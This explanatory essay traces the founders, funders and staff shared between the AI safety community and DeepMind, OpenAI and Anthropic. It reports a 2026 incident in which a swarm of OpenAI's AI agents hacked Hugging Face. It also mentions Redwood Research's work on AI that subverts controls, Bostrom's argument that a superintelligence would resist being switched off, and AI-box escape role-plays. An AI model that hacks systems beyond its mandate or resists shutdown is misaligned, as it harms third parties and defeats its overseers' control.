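# Shared founders and funders between frontier AI companies and the AI safety community

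## The AI safety community, its funders and the question

The AI safety community is the loose network of researchers, donors, forums and nonprofits that works on catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence. Its main technical subject is alignment, the study of how to make AI systems, including very capable ones, do what their developers or users intend. In the 2000s this research was a fringe interest with a handful of paid staff. Today the frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general models of their time) employ alignment teams and publish policies on dangerous capabilities.

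Three of the large companies that pay for AI safety research, DeepMind (founded in 2010 and now part of Google), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021), had founders or early funders who already worried about dangerous AI. Some of the same people also funded the research field. The companies' support is therefore not simply a judgment by outsiders that an obscure field was worth paying for. It is unclear how far the field persuaded the industry, and how far members of the field started part of the industry and took their research with them.

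### The circle before 2015

The oldest organisation in the network is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original aim was to speed up the development of AI, but Yudkowsky came to fear that future systems could far exceed human intelligence and endanger people. From 2005 the institute operated in Silicon Valley and concentrated on that risk. It stayed small, and in 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley.

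Its conference, the Singularity Summit, had a wider reach. Yudkowsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started it at Stanford in 2006, and it ran every year until 2012. Working roboticists such as Rodney Brooks and Sebastian Thrun spoke there, so people who feared advanced AI met people who built it and people who could finance it. The institute sold the summit and its own name in December 2012, and a month later it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

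The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. Its first money came from James Martin, who gave the university more than £70 million in 2005. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, records that only a small portion of the gift went to the institute. Much of the history of these years comes from participants. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is a history by a former staff member, who warned readers that it would be neither unbiased nor complete.

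People in the network argued in public on the web forum LessWrong. Benjamin Todd's December 2024 essay *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* groups LessWrong with MIRI and a few smaller organisations as "the rationality community". This community overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Many AI safety donors and staff come from EA. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes EA as a social and ideological movement as well as a philanthropic one.

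The Future of Humanity Institute also shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The institute's staff included Toby Ord, who had founded Giving What We Can in 2009. Members of that society pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. By 2015 the effective altruism movement was large enough to fill a three-day conference in Mountain View, California, where the speakers included Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI later that year.

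### The funders

Dustin Moskovitz made his fortune co-founding Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that advises them, grew out of a project that began in 2012 at GiveWell, a charity evaluator co-founded by Holden Karnofsky. Good Ventures funds most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends.

Karnofsky described the method, which he called hits-based giving, at a public event recorded in Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell San Francisco Research Event June 6, 2017* (2017). Under this approach, a funder may back ten projects and accept nine failures if the tenth does enough good to make up for them. He and Tuna gave final approval to grants, though program officers could spend about a tenth of their portfolios on projects neither of them found convincing. On AI, he said Open Philanthropy was trying to "build a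 field" around people researching how to reduce the risks, so it was shaping the discipline as well as funding it. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and that year it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, across all its causes.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, has been the other steady funder. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts, and invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Since 2019 he has given mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where part-time evaluators recommend the grants. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 86% of that year's roughly $34 million went to AI.

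Tallinn's fund is a less clear alternative to Moskovitz's money than it used to be. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest kept by the crowdfunding platform Manifund, shows that Moskovitz joined the fund as a second funder in 2026. He is to supply $29 million of the main round's $63 million, and Tallinn $34 million.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a major funder of AI safety for less than a year. His foundation's Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had given roughly $32 million to the field by August. FTX went bankrupt in November, and nonprofits lost promised grants that they had relied on. Some had to return money they had received. FTX had also bought a large stake in Anthropic.

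### How concentrated the money is

Todd estimated in 2024 that more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding came from Good Ventures through Open Philanthropy. His figure leaves out government money and company spending on in-house researchers. He added that organisations eligible for this money often got about 80% of their funding from that one donor.

Manifund's digest, updated on 1 November 2026, has the newest figures.

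| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| All others listed | about 32 | about 238 |
| Total | about 566 | about 1,852 |

By these numbers, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the listed total in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. The percentages are rough because Manifund describes many of the entries as best guesses, some money appears twice when funders give to one another, and $85 million of Coefficient's 2025 figure belongs to a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Without that fund, the 2025 share is about 67%. The figures again leave out company research budgets and most government spending.

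Coefficient's share is expected to fall because other funders are growing faster, not because it is giving less. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, a narrower count than Manifund's. In August 2026 alone, the organisation committed $352 million. The largest new funder is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Without the foundation, Coefficient's expected share for 2026 rises to about 62%. Part of the diversification therefore comes from a frontier company's parent body, which had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November.

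Few of the other large donors are recent converts. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reported that, apart from OpenAI's foundation, the big funders had been in the field for a long time, and that the growing prominence of AI had not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors. If many outsiders had come to accept the field's case, one might have expected more of them among its donors by now.

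Concentrated funding affects grantees' daily work. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, compares it to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. He recalls strategy meetings at which staff asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Lewars acknowledges that his firm, which advises donors, would gain from a wider spread of funders. Coefficient Giving's own staff make a milder version of the same point in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). They say their organisation and Good Ventures account for "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and they ask other donors to correct Coefficient's blind spots.

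However, concentrated funding has not made the community uniform. Todd reported that Good Ventures, the largest donor, had stopped funding the rationality community, including LessWrong and MIRI. These were some of the oldest institutions in the AI safety community, and they had to seek other funding.

### What adoption could validate

When a company sets up an alignment team, that might be evidence that the risk is real, that particular methods work, or that the field is mature. Evidence for one of these claims can be very weak evidence for another.

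One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of which of its outputs are better. Even a company unconcerned about catastrophic risk has a good reason to use RLHF, since customers prefer a model that follows instructions. Its wide use is decent evidence that it works on current products, but little evidence about whether it would restrain a far more capable system, and almost none about whether such a system would be dangerous.

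MIRI had concentrated on the risk from AI since 2005, but in 2023 its leaders shifted their priorities from technical research to policy and public communication. They now advocate an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. A person can be certain that AI is dangerous and have no confidence in the available methods for making it safe. A company whose founders believe in the danger might likewise hire alignment researchers because of that belief, before anyone knows whether the researchers' techniques will work.

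A field's maturity depends more on its institutions than on its beliefs. A mature field should have agreed standards of evidence, reviewers who do not depend on the people they review, and enough separate funders that no single donor could close a research group by withdrawing support. Growth alone does not produce these. Coefficient's staff report that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them, which suggests that the field is growing quickly and is still short of experienced workers.

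### Two readings of the same facts

External validation means that people who had no prior stake in a field, and were free to reject its work, accept it. On the external-validation reading, industry's adoption of alignment work comes close to this. Companies compete for researchers and computing power, and every person on an alignment team could be working on something else. Most of the companies' investors and customers have no connection with LessWrong or EA. Competing businesses would find it hard to defend useless work year after year, whatever their founders once believed.

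The other reading is that the same community is acting through new institutions. People who already believed in the risk started companies, hired colleagues who shared that belief and took money from donors who did too. They would have set up alignment teams whether or not the research was any good, because they founded the companies partly to do it. On this reading, the teams are evidence of the community's success at building institutions, but whether its ideas are good remains an open question.

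A recent episode fits either reading. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI brought in outside investigators. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that one of the two key organisations was Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems even when they try to subvert the controls. OpenAI was in serious trouble and wanted Redwood's expertise, which looks like practical validation. But Coefficient helped Redwood get started and still funds it, and in 2017, under its old name, it also gave OpenAI $30 million.

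Research groups' descriptions of their support contain the same ambiguity. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI described commitments from a diverse group of funders as a "strong vote of confidence" in its agenda. The five funders it names represent perhaps two or three independent judgements. They are Coefficient, SFF, a Georgetown University centre that Coefficient has also supported, a fund backed by the frontier companies' trade body, and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Schmidt Sciences has the least obvious connection to the others.

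### Kinds of tie

"Connected to the AI safety community" can mean anything from control of a company to a friendship. The documented ties are of six kinds: founding, investment, donation, board membership, employment, and family or household.

Founders have the most influence at the start, because they choose a company's purpose and its first staff. In KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan recalls that when he and Dario Amodei, now the company's chief executive, were doctoral students, they spent a car journey discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, published an essay in 2019 on why he identified as an effective altruist.

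Unlike a donor, an investor gains when the company does well, which matters when a funder also pays for policy work that could affect the company. In October 2026 Coefficient announced that it and Good Ventures would by default keep no stake in the for-profit AI companies they invest in, and would give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Donors can still gain influence by attaching conditions to a gift, and they sometimes get a board seat, which comes with a vote and access to confidential plans.

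Employees are by far the most numerous link between the companies and the AI safety community. Coefficient funds MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers whose alumni work at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Attending a conference is weak evidence about any one person, but a difference that large is some evidence of where a company recruits.

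Family and household ties carry no formal power, but they can create a conflict of interest, and they allow views to pass between a funder and a company without any record. One person can also have several kinds of ties. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined OpenAI's board in connection with the 2017 grant. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and now works at Anthropic, where he led the latest revision of the company's main safety policy.

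## DeepMind: its founders and first investors

DeepMind was the first frontier AI company with ties to the AI safety community. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. Most of its early ties to the community came from Legg. He had written about the dangers of superintelligent machines before the company existed, and his work had won a Singularity Institute prize.

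### Legg's thesis and the Singularity Institute

Legg is a New Zealander who trained in mathematics and became a software engineer. TIME reported in a 2023 profile that he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in those years and came to think there was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He took the estimate seriously enough to return to university, and in 2003 he began a doctorate under Marcus Hutter in Lugano, Switzerland.

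Hutter had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that learns to act optimally in any environment where a general agent could do so. AIXI assumes unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it, but researchers can use it to prove theorems about extremely intelligent machines. Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), is mostly work of this kind. He used Hutter's theory to define a general measure of machine intelligence and proved limits on how simple a very general prediction algorithm can be.

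In the last chapter, Legg turned from mathematics to whether building intelligent machines is a good idea. He argued that there were several possible routes to such machines, including brain simulation and artificial evolution, and that nobody could be confident all of them would fail. If one succeeded, the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, a process the mathematician I. J. Good had called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Legg added that societies settle ethical questions slowly, citing the centuries of argument over racial and gender equality. He concluded that people should prepare while such machines still seemed unlikely, because waiting until they seemed likely would leave too little time.

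Legg called the Singularity Institute "perhaps the premier organisation" for the safe development of powerful AI, but noted that none of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. He also listed the well-known speakers at the institute's 2007 conference as a sign that the subject was gaining respect. One of them was Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first major investor.

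The institute was interested in Legg's field too. Its core readings included a work by Hutter, and a doctoral student associated with it was examining whether AIXI could help in studying the safety of intelligent machines. After finishing his thesis, Legg won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize, according to his biography in the Oxford Martin School's seminar notice *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010). The prize shows that the institute's circle valued his work, but his career did not depend on the institute. The Swiss National Science Foundation funded his doctoral research and then gave him a postdoctoral grant.

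The March 2010 seminar was about how to build intelligent machines. Legg argued that neuroscience now offered useful design ideas for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do practically any intellectual task a person can. During the same period, he was also warning about AGI while helping to design it.

### His views on extinction

Legg set out his views on the risk in a 2011 interview on LessWrong, when he was already DeepMind's chief scientist. He gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. When asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as the number one risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

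So the company did not adopt Legg's concern later for the sake of its reputation. Part of the reason he was nevertheless helping to build the technology appears in the same interview. Asked whether researchers should learn to make AI provably friendly before attempting general intelligence, Legg replied that this was a chicken-and-egg problem. Nobody knew how a human-level AI would work, so an abstract analysis of its safety would be very shaky. On this view, a person who fears AGI has a reason to work on it, because safety research needs something concrete to study.

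Legg's argument has a gap, because understanding how an AGI might work is different from trying to build one. Researchers could in principle study a family of designs, establish which are safe, and only then start building. His position is more persuasive if theory without working systems leads nowhere, but in 2011 there was little evidence either way.

Legg also thought that the study of AGI risk needed much more money, but that its main obstacle was cultural. He predicted that it would stay on the fringe until people began to expect human-level AI within their lifetimes. If he was right, the field's standing would rise with progress in AI, regardless of the quality of its research. Something like this happened in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two Turing Award winners who had dismissed Legg's dates, now expected human-level AI within five to 20 years. Both were outsiders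 and free to go on disagreeing. However, they had changed their minds about when such AI would arrive, which is little evidence about whether alignment research works.

### The approach to Thiel

Legg met Hassabis in 2009 at University College London, where both were researchers. Hassabis had been one of the world's best chess players for his age, written the video game *Theme Park* and run a games studio, which he closed in 2005 to take a doctorate in neuroscience. In *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 report for the Economist's magazine *1843*, Hodson quotes an old Go mentor who remembers that Hassabis had a plan at 20 for getting into AI.

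Nothing in this history suggests that Hassabis got his interest in AGI from the safety community. A LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of him, describes him as someone who thinks of himself as a pure scientist and wants to surpass Newton and Einstein in understanding reality. DeepMind's mission, to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, fits that description.

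The community did give Hassabis access to money. Thiel funded the Singularity Summit, and Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak there. He succeeded in August 2010. His talk proposed building AGI by imitating how the brain processes information, without copying its physical wiring. The opening slide showed the DeepMind logo, the company's first public appearance. According to Hodson, the lecture was a pretext for getting a minute with Thiel.

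Hassabis had a minute with Thiel at a party at Thiel's house, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), which relays the New York Times' reporting. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the bishop and the knight, which have the same nominal value but very different strengths. Thiel agreed to meet all three founders the next day.

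DeepMind raised £2 million in its first funding round, and Hodson attributes £1.4 million of it to Thiel. Business Insider gives Thiel's investment as about $2.25 million, roughly the same sum at the exchange rate then. Hassabis said in 2017 that Thiel had never invested outside the United States before DeepMind. A London company with no product would have struggled to reach him through the usual channels, so the conference probably helped a good deal.

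### What the investors wanted

Thiel financed the community's institutions without sharing its main worry. In his talk at the 2009 summit, he said his biggest fear, ahead of a robot uprising, was that the Singularity (the point at which machines begin to improve themselves very quickly) would take too long to come. He thought the world needed new technology to hold off economic decline. An investor with that fear has a strong reason to fund an AGI company but no special reason to ask it to be careful.

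Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, seems to have invested in DeepMind for commercial reasons. Luke Nosek was the partner who pressed for the investment. The evidence for this comes only from second-hand summaries of Mallaby's account, by Shortform (2026) and Summify, but both describe Nosek as backing an unusual founder when most people in the business thought AI was a dead end. This is normal venture capital reasoning. Google paid about $600 million for DeepMind, and Hodson puts the return to Thiel and the other early investors at 5,000%.

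Jaan Tallinn invested in DeepMind because of his concern about AI safety. He took no part in the first round, but his investment fund joined the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the company, worth roughly $6 million at Google's price. He also served for a time as an investor director, which gave him more of a voice than the 1% suggests. People often write that Tallinn and Thiel funded DeepMind, which exaggerates Tallinn's part by implying that the two started it together, and he has publicly corrected this.

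Other shareholders invested for mixed or purely financial reasons. Horizons Ventures, the investment firm of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, had no evident link to the safety community. Elon Musk also held shares, and his alarm at Google's purchase of DeepMind helped lead him to found a rival.

The safety community's main contribution to DeepMind was one of its founders, Legg, and an introduction to Thiel. DeepMind would have been a different company without Legg, and Hassabis might never have met Thiel if not for the Singularity Summit. Very little of the early capital came from people investing to make AI safer. Without Tallinn's money, DeepMind would still have had Thiel's £1.4 million, and by the second round it had other investors to turn to.

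### The ethics board

The founders tried several times to limit who could control their technology. Their best opportunity came with the sale to Google, because Hassabis had other money and did not have to sell. He spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms.

Hodson reported that Google and DeepMind signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract drafted by senior London barristers. Under it, an Ethics Board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology whenever that technology came into existence, and Google could not take it over unilaterally. One source told Hodson that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing and was not just a cosmetic concession.

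This was a remarkable promise for a company to make about something it had just bought, but it covered AGI, which did not exist, so it placed no obvious restraint on what Google did in the meantime. Google and DeepMind never published the names of the board's members, and another source said that all three founders sat on it. Outsiders could not tell whether the board was doing anything.

The oversight board met only once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. By the end of that year Musk had co-founded OpenAI, which made him a competitor of DeepMind. Four years later, Hodson's sources still described the board as legally powerful. Both accounts can be true, because a board with authority only over a future technology can keep that legal authority while doing nothing.

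A smaller experiment in oversight ended similarly. In 2016 DeepMind set up a health division, led by Suleyman, to build software that would warn doctors when patients were getting worse. Because the work used sensitive patient records, Suleyman appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division and moved DeepMind's health team into it, and the panel ended.

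### Project Mario

After the single meeting, the founders asked Google for a stronger safeguard, a separate legal structure for DeepMind, so that no one corporation would control AGI if DeepMind built it. Mallaby calls this effort Project Mario. The talks lasted years, and Google ended them in 2021 without granting the separation.

DeepMind's accounts help to explain why. In 2017 it spent £200 million on staff alone, charged other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, £54 million for its services, and lost £282 million. The founders had some leverage. Researchers were loyal to Hassabis and might have followed him elsewhere, victories such as AlphaGo's defeat of a champion Go player brought Google good publicity, and Larry Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, was sympathetic. But none of this was a legal right, and a laboratory that needed hundreds of millions of pounds a year from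 its owner could not easily leave.

These efforts are some evidence that the founders cared about safety, because they took a great deal of time, and a company interested only in appearances could have settled for a public statement of principles. But most founders who sell a company would like to keep control of it, and a board on which they sit, with power over the company's most valuable technology, serves that aim as well as it serves safety. Both motives were probably present, and the terms of the agreement do not show how much each one mattered.

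According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, so his book probably covers what Hassabis wanted well but may be more generous to him than to Google. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, but not to Hassabis, who declined to be interviewed. Despite their different leanings, both accounts include a serious attempt to limit Google's control, so it is fairly safe to believe that there was one.

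In 2026, Google agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for a very wide range of purposes, including autonomous weapons. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to prevent the agreement, failed and resigned. The 2026 commentary *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* calls the episode a cautionary tale because, it says, Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like this would happen.

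### The safety team

DeepMind's work on safety fared better than its governance. TIME credits Legg with leading the company's technical AGI safety team since its early days. According to a 2017 article cited in the encyclopedia entry *Shane Legg*, his job as chief scientist also included supervising recruitment and helping decide where DeepMind should focus its research.

The team also recruited from the AI safety community. Victoria Krakovna, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn and others, joined it as a researcher. In 2017 Legg and a colleague co-wrote a paper with researchers at OpenAI that became a foundation of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

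Legg also told job applicants how soon AGI might arrive and what could go wrong, partly to see how they reacted, since many people found the idea "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, told TIME that her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future. This approach selected for people who could take AGI seriously, though not necessarily for people who were very worried about it. By 2023, an internal group that Legg had started for employees interested in AGI had around 600 members, about a quarter of the staff. The group was about AGI in general, so its size does not measure support for safety research.

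Legg himself was more optimistic by then. He put the chance of solving the technical problem of alignment by 2028 at 70%, and thought many pessimists had failed to notice how much progress there had been. He also said that Google DeepMind was making its new Gemini models behave by using the same range of alignment techniques as other developers, or variants of them.

The team survived both the sale to Google and the April 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other large AI laboratory, and later took the name AGI Safety and Alignment. Legg became chief AGI scientist at the time of the merger. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported in August 2026 that Hassabis was giving up day-to-day control to become Google DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist.

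Google's continued support for the team is the closest thing in this history to external validation. Google did not grow out of the safety community and could have closed the team at any time after 2014. It has funded the team for more than a decade, which suggests that it finds the work useful or at least worth having. This is weak evidence, though, because keeping a team takes much less conviction than starting one. Google acquired the team as a small part of a laboratory that it wanted for other reasons, and one of the laboratory's founders ran the team.

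## OpenAI: the concerns behind its founding

Elon Musk and Sam Altman launched OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015, almost two years after Google bought DeepMind. Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Altman was president of Y Combinator (YC), a firm that funds and advises start-ups. Their motives are better documented than those of DeepMind's founders because Musk later sued OpenAI, and the case made many of the founders' private emails public.

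### Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference

According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) became a best-seller with the argument that true AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. Bostrom reasoned that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. He also thought that the first group to build a superintelligence might get so far ahead that no rival could restrain it. A reader who accepts both points has reason to fear both an uncontrolled superintelligence and one controlled by a single company.

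Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The book can't have been the only source of his concern, since Google's purchase of DeepMind had alarmed him months before it came out.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Jaan Tallinn had helped found a year earlier, held a multi-day conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. The attendees included Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the risk for a decade, and people who were building the technology, including DeepMind's three founders and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who became OpenAI's research director at the end of that year. Musk also attended. The institute also published an open letter, which many AI researchers signed, calling for more work on making AI robust and beneficial.

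Musk then gave the institute $10 million to distribute as research grants. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, so his gift could have funded both for about five years. He was therefore one of the AI safety community's largest donors before he co-founded OpenAI.

### Altman's posts on machine intelligence

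In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post from early 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He argued that a machine could destroy people without malice, for example by taking resources they were using, much as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands. Bostrom had made the same argument in *Superintelligence*, which Altman recommended as the best thing he had seen on the subject.

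In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked governments to regulate the development of such machines. He wanted companies to periodically show regulators their current capabilities and, beyond a certain point, to adopt safeguards such as keeping computers off networks and requiring human approval for each round of self-improvement. He also proposed public money for groups that complied, especially those doing safety research. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to implement several of his ideas, and he thought the necessary research was almost entirely separate from existing work on making AI more capable.

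At the end of the second post, Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts. Three of them had ties to the AI safety community: Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI; Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy; and Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the Chinese company Baidu. Altman singled out Amodei ("especially Dario"). So members of the community were helping him write about the danger months before OpenAI existed.

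In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. The compliment was barbed, because Yudkowsky wanted AI development to stop.

Altman knew why he had started OpenAI, so his statement deserves some weight. But it is a short remark made seven years later, partly to tease a critic, and he did not explain what Yudkowsky had done. Documents from 2015 support an indirect influence. Muehlhauser led the institute that Yudkowsky had founded, and Altman's second post refers to the "AI-in-a-box" thought experiments, best known from role-playing exercises in which Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk its way out of confinement. Yudkowsky's name does not appear in the published emails from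 that year. It is reasonable to believe that his ideas helped persuade OpenAI's founders that AGI was important, but there is no sign that he helped plan the company or approved of it.

### The founders' emails

The forum compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails from the lawsuit and from two posts that OpenAI published in 2024. The collection is a partly redacted selection, and the people who released the emails were opponents in court, but the founders wrote them years before the dispute.

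Altman proposed the laboratory to Musk on 25 May 2015. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world.

In June Altman added that the laboratory should aim to build general AI before anyone else did and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as a "first-class requirement". He proposed that five people govern the technology: Musk, Altman himself, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, who was already Open Philanthropy's main funder. Researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built, which Altman hoped would reduce conflicts of interest. Musk agreed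 to all of it, but this board was never formed. In November Altman proposed bylaws that would require the directors' consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

These plans clearly show a fear of uncontrolled AI. However, Altman was trying to recruit Musk, whose views on AI were well known, so he had an incentive to stress whatever Musk cared about. Altman's blog posts are useful evidence because he had published the same fears there before he made the proposal.

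Altman's reasoning also assumes that a new laboratory would reduce the danger on balance, which he did not defend in the published emails from 2015. If AGI is inevitable, a careful new laboratory might make it more likely that a careful group builds it first, but it might also speed up the race and leave every group with less time for safety. He had called for regulation in March, and in June told Musk that a planned public letter on the subject should wait until the laboratory was under way.

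Musk wrote more about DeepMind than about machines escaping control. In February 2016 he told his co-founders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". By then DeepMind's oversight board had held its only meeting, at the headquarters of one of Musk's companies. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's fear that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create one.

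A person could fear that AI will give one company too much power and still believe that AI will be easy to control, since a dictator needs an AI that obeys him. Alignment research might prevent an accident, but it does not by itself stop a company from gaining that power. The founders' worry about Google is therefore strong evidence of why they wanted a rival laboratory, but much weaker evidence that they valued alignment work.

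Some of the founders also simply wanted to build AGI. When Musk wondered in 2016 why researchers were taking so long to work out how machines could form concepts, Sutskever replied with a list of unsolved problems and said the field still lacked key ideas, which came from top people. In July 2017 he sent Musk a plan to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 and its staff from 55 to 200 by 2020. He wrote that with enough money they had a real chance to set "the initial conditions under which AGI is born". It is hard to tell scientific ambition from concern about the outcome in that sentence, and Sutskever may not have separated them himself.

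### The launch and the first donors

OpenAI named nine donors in its launch statement on 11 December 2015. Six were individuals: Altman, Brockman, Musk, Peter Thiel, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the YC co-founder Jessica Livingston. The others were Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology company Infosys and YC's research nonprofit. Only Musk and Thiel had a clear record of funding the AI safety community, and Thiel had been more worried that progress would be too slow. Tallinn and Moskovitz were not on the list, although a later mission page lists Asana, the software company Moskovitz co-founded, among firms that gave OpenAI free access to their products.

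The Future of Life Institute (2015) republished the statement the same day, including the claim that the donors had committed $1 billion. The figure came from Musk. Brockman had planned to announce $100 million, but Musk told him in November that they needed a much bigger number to avoid "sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. Musk promised to cover whatever the other donors did not provide.

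The statement warned that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years. Fortune (2024), citing OpenAI's figures, reported that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. The total of roughly $135 million includes money from donors who arrived after the launch.

Recruitment shaped the wording as well as the number. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that "the whole point" of the release was to attract top talent. Both men drafted openings about benefiting humanity without any duty to make money and about spreading the power of AI widely. Neither draft mentioned extinction or loss of control. The published statement later said that human-level AI could do immense damage if built or used incorrectly, but a job candidate who read only the opening would not have learned that the co-chairs thought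 AI might end the human race.

On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the new staff. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. According to Altman, the recruits were saying that DeepMind's offers did not have "do the right thing" on their side. A public mission therefore helped a laboratory that paid less than its competitors to recruit. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". In the same email he called for more work on the control problem, because it would not matter who won if everyone died. He seems to have believed in safety and also known that it helped OpenAI's reputation.

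### The dispute over openness

OpenAI planned to counter concentrated power by spreading AI as widely as possible. In a launch interview with the journalist Steven Levy, Altman said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would also empower a villain, "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that many AIs in many hands would be able to stop the occasional bad actor, just as most people together restrain a few criminals. He thought a single AI with no counterweight was far more dangerous.

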